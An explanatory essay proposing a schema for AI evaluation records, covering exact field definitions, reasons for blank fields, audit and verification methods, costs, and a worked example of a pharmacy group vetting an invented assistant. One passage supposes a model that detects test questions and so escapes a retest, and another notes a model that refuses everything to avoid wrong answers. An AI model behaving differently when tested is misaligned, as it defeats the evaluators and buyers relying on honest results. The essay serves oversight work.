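### A small core with exact definitions

Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields, which is a sensible size, and the AI Disclosures Project also recommends starting small. A field belongs in the core only if the named reader's decision depends on it. Everything else can stay in the prose card, where developers have room to explain. Developers may then neglect whatever the core leaves out, so the buyers should review the core regularly and add any field whose absence led to a bad purchase.

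Each field needs an exact definition, because even a technical term can have several. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also reports a "hallucination rate", but one version of it divides by the number of responses after leaving out those in which the model declined to answer. The table applies both definitions to the two invented models from the earlier example, assuming that neither gave any partly correct answers:

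| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 |
| Declined | 80 | 420 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |

Model B looks better by the first definition and Model A by the second. A schema can avoid this problem by including fields for the counts, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

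"Verified" is just as ambiguous. On Hugging Face, it means that the test ran on the company's own computing service using a standard testing program called Inspect, so the label is evidence about how the test was run. On a site run by a group of evaluation researchers, it means only that the results came through the submitting organisation's own account, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*. A schema should have separate fields for who submitted a result and who repeated the test.

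### Three kinds of blank

A field can be blank because the developer never ran the test, kept the result private, or sells a product to which the test does not apply, or because a program lost the answer. The G7 group's advice to mark missing version numbers as unknown is a good start, but a buyer's response will depend on why the field is blank. The buyer can ask the developer to run a missing test, or offer to sign a confidentiality agreement to see a private result.

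Developers will be tempted to pick the least embarrassing value, such as "not applicable" for a child-safety test of a product that children use. The schema should therefore define when each value is allowed. For example, it could permit "not applicable" for an image-recognition test only if the product does not accept images.

### What every result needs

A score is hard to interpret without the exact model version, the test method, the date, the number of tries and the tester's name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a JSON schema that covers most of this, built with feedback from about 150 researchers. It cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with one test harness and 48.8 with another. Both scores can be reported honestly, but a buyer who compared one of them with a rival's score from the other harness could easily choose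 the wrong model.

Few published results include enough detail to prevent this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 100,000 results from 30 organisations and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the 180 pairs of model and test that had results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some settings may have been in the original documents but lost when the results were added to the database, as probably happened with the blank intended-use fields. Even so, a program reading these records could not have repeated the tests.

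More detail does not guarantee that a repeated test will match the original. When Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three older models, they could not compare the results of one test. Their run and the official one followed the same procedure but used different questions, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A record should therefore include a digital fingerprint of the question set, which would reveal such a change.

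Most buyers will not want to read these settings. Reuel and colleagues therefore produce two views of the same record. Researchers see which settings are missing, while officials and other non-specialists see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### A record for a factual-error test

Suppose Norwell wants to sell its assistant to the group of pharmacies. It built the assistant on Halden 4, an invented model from another company, and hired an invented evaluator, Tarn Testing, to measure how often the assistant gets facts about medicines wrong. The record could look like this:

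```
{
  "schema_version":     "1.0",
  "record_id":          "norwell-0412",
  "product":            "Norwell Assist 2",
  "product_version":    "2.3.1",
  "supplier_model":     "halden-4-2026-08-15",
  "supplier_record":    "halden-1187",
  "test":               "PharmacyFacts",
  "test_version":       "1.2",
  "test_date":          "2026-10-12",
  "web_search":         false,
  "safeguards":         "as sold",
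  "questions":          1000,
  "tries_per_question": 3,
  "correct":            2490,
  "partly_correct":     60,
  "wrong":              90,
  "declined":           360,
  "graded_by":          "Tarn Grader 1.4",
  "run_by":             "Tarn Testing",
  "evaluator_record":   "tarn-2291",
  "training_overlap":   "not_tested",
  "replaces":           "not_applicable"
}
```

The last two fields show that nobody has checked whether the test questions were in the training data, and that this record does not correct an earlier one. The pharmacies' software applies the following rule:

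1. Refuse the product if the record is missing, if a required field is blank or invalid, or if the four counts do not add up to the number of questions times the number of tries.
2. Refuse it if the tested version is not the one on sale, or if the test is more than 180 days old.
3. Fetch the evaluator's record from the evaluator's own website, and refuse the product if the counts differ. If the developer ran the test itself, ask an employee to arrange a retest.
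4. Refuse the product if more than 5% of the answers were wrong or fewer than 75% were correct.
5. If any field contains "not tested" or "not disclosed", ask an employee to decide whether that matters. The employee can waive a check that depends on the missing information.

If the record is accurate, the product passes the first four steps. The counts add up to 3,000, with 83% correct and 3% wrong. Even if the assistant always gave the same answer on all three tries, leaving only 1,000 independent observations, the margin of error on the 3% would be about one percentage point. The software then alerts an employee that nobody has tested for training overlap. The employee could approve the purchase or first try the assistant on new questions.

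Suppose instead that Norwell leaves out the number of tries. The software rejects the product and shows which field is missing, and Norwell can probably supply the number within minutes. If Norwell has not run the test and marks the counts "not tested", the case goes to an employee, who might still buy the assistant for a task where errors matter less. Products honestly marked "not tested" need some chance of being bought, or developers would do better to make up a number.

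A false record is harder to catch. Suppose Tarn counted 240 wrong answers out of 3,000, or 8%, and Norwell reports 150 of them as correct. The total is unchanged, so Norwell's record is valid, but the software compares it with Tarn's own record, which has the true counts, and refuses the product. If Norwell claims to have run the test itself, there is no second record to compare. But a retest with 300 new questions would produce about 24 wrong answers, where Norwell's figures imply nine. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

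The rule fails if both records are wrong in the same way. Norwell might have given Tarn a more careful version of the assistant than the one it sells. Retesting the product on sale would probably expose the difference. A retest may not help if the model detects test questions, so the pharmacies would also have to watch for errors in actual use.

### Records from test logs

Norwell would find it harder to change the counts if software copied them straight from the test log. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want to generate whole cards this way, and Batzner and colleagues already offer programs that convert the logs of three widely used testing tools into their format. MLPerf, a group of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, has long required companies to submit their log files with every result and describe the computer in a fixed JSON format. A program checks each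 submission before MLPerf accepts it.

A developer could still edit the log. Some processors have a protected area that can calculate fingerprints of a model, its inputs and its outputs, then sign them. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes how such signed evidence could support model cards that outsiders can verify. In earlier systems, someone could swap the model after the processor had taken its fingerprint. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) proposes to prevent this by proving that a particular run produced the reported output. The same paper notes that purely mathematical proofs are far slower. For logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, they took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself.

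Neither logs nor signatures stop a developer from running several tests and publishing only the best result. MLPerf's rules let companies withdraw results shortly before publication. Developers could publicly register each planned test before running it, so readers would notice if a result never appeared. Reuel and colleagues' schema has a field for a link to such a registration, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

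### Second records and suppliers' records

Comparing two parties' records, as the pharmacies' software does, is rarely possible today. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-test pairs in their data. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Many of these differences probably come from different settings, so a buyer who treated every mismatch as a lie would reject many honest developers. Two records of the same run should match exactly, but results from separate runs need some tolerance. MLPerf's review committee, for example, can let errors go uncorrected if they change performance by less than 2% in total.

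The second record must also be kept where the developer cannot remove it. The EvalEval Coalition notes that anyone can submit a score for any model on Hugging Face, but the model's developer can reject the submission or hide the result on its own page. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may also be too lenient. Ad exchanges have a similar conflict of interest, since they earn money from the dubious sites they approve. To avoid this, the pharmacies could choose the evaluator and share the cost.

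A system card can link to a supplier's record for facts the card's publisher may not know. Norwell, for example, probably doesn't know what data Halden used to train Halden 4. If Norwell's card links to Halden's record, Norwell doesn't have to guess, and buyers can see which company is responsible for each fact. If Halden withdraws the August version of its model, software can also detect that Norwell tested a version that is no longer in service.

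Links can spread mistakes, as the faulty guides from makers of app components did. Norwell should rely on Halden only for facts that Norwell's work cannot change, such as the training data. Norwell's instructions and safeguards may affect how often the assistant is wrong, so Halden's error rate cannot replace a test of the finished product.

### Corrections and audits

Developers should correct a record by publishing a new one, not by quietly changing the old one. Batzner and colleagues propose keeping every accepted record and linking the old version to its replacement. A record based on faulty data would stay online, marked "retracted" with a short reason. Anyone who had relied on it could find out what changed, and software could alert buyers. The proposal is largely untested because no one had yet disputed the project's data.

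A correction log can make a careful developer look worse than one that never checks its work. Random audits would help buyers tell them apart. If auditors examined 200 randomly chosen records and found ten that were false, they could report an error rate of 5%, give or take about three percentage points. With separate rates for each large developer and each field, buyers would see which claims to trust and the schema's designers would see which definitions to fix.

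Audits also deter lying if they are frequent enough. In the earlier example, lying was worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught was below 5%. To deter it, auditors would have to examine more than 5% of records if they detected every false one they examined, or more than 10% if they missed half.

MLPerf's practice suggests how such audits could work. Under its rules, audit results are due before publication, and companies that submit benchmark results can object to one another's. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find mistakes. But they also vote on disputes that affect their own results, and the committee's deliberations are confidential, so buyers would still want auditors with no stake in the outcome.

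The US telecommunications agency NTIA has concluded that AI audits need set criteria and that disclosing their scope and method is critical. One commenter told the agency that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurances. For Norwell's record, suitable questions would include whether the log contains 90 wrong answers and whether the tested version was the one on sale, but not whether the assistant is "safe".

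### What the rules would cost

Simple tests are cheap to run. Batzner and colleagues estimate that putting a thousand short questions to a mid-priced model costs about $1, including grading by another model. Tests of agents cost much more. In their data, one run through CocoaBench, a set of tasks for agents, cost between $111 and $342 for most of the agents listed. Even these sums are small compared with the cost of staff. Under MLPerf's audit guidelines, both sides sign a confidentiality agreement before an audit session, which requires remote access to the tested computer and is expected to take between four hours and several days.

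Those costs could push small developers out of the market if buyers demanded every test from everyone. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose automation, which helps with updating records but does not cover the cost of an evaluator. Buyers could ask for outside tests only when errors would do serious harm, and let small developers link to their suppliers' records for the rest. Free validators, like the one CMS gave hospitals, would also help.

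Developers have a reason to game any field that decides a purchase. An assistant that declined every question would give no wrong answers, which is why the pharmacies also require 75% to be correct. Jackson and colleagues' main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and they point out that a model that refused to answer anything would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Developers can also train models on published questions. Jackson and colleagues publish only some of theirs, which makes this harder but also means outsiders can't repeat the full test. Buyers could add a few new questions each year.

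Some results are dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon. For these, a developer could enter "not disclosed", give the reason, and name an outside body that has seen the result. The AI Disclosures Project suggests that software could let outsiders audit AI systems without exposing private data. Judging by Google's confidential entries in sellers.json, developers might still use secrecy as a general excuse. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the "not disclosed" entries too, and publish how often the reason was justified.

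Developers may also cite trade secrets. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that companies classify too much data as proprietary, since most training data comes from public sources. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the selection of public data can itself be valuable. But none of the fields in Norwell's record would reveal how Halden chose its data, so trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold a basic test record.

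New capabilities will make any schema incomplete. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that theirs works best for text tests of single models and only partly covers images and teams of agents. They number each version of the schema and leave old records valid under the version in force when developers submitted them. Buyers' software should ignore fields it does not recognise, so that developers can add new ones without breaking old programs. It should still reject a record that lacks a required field.

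The tests themselves need expiry dates. If nearly every assistant scores 99% on PharmacyFacts, the result no longer helps the pharmacies choose, and the group should replace the test. The group could then compare new products directly with old ones only if an evaluator ran both tests on the same products for a while.
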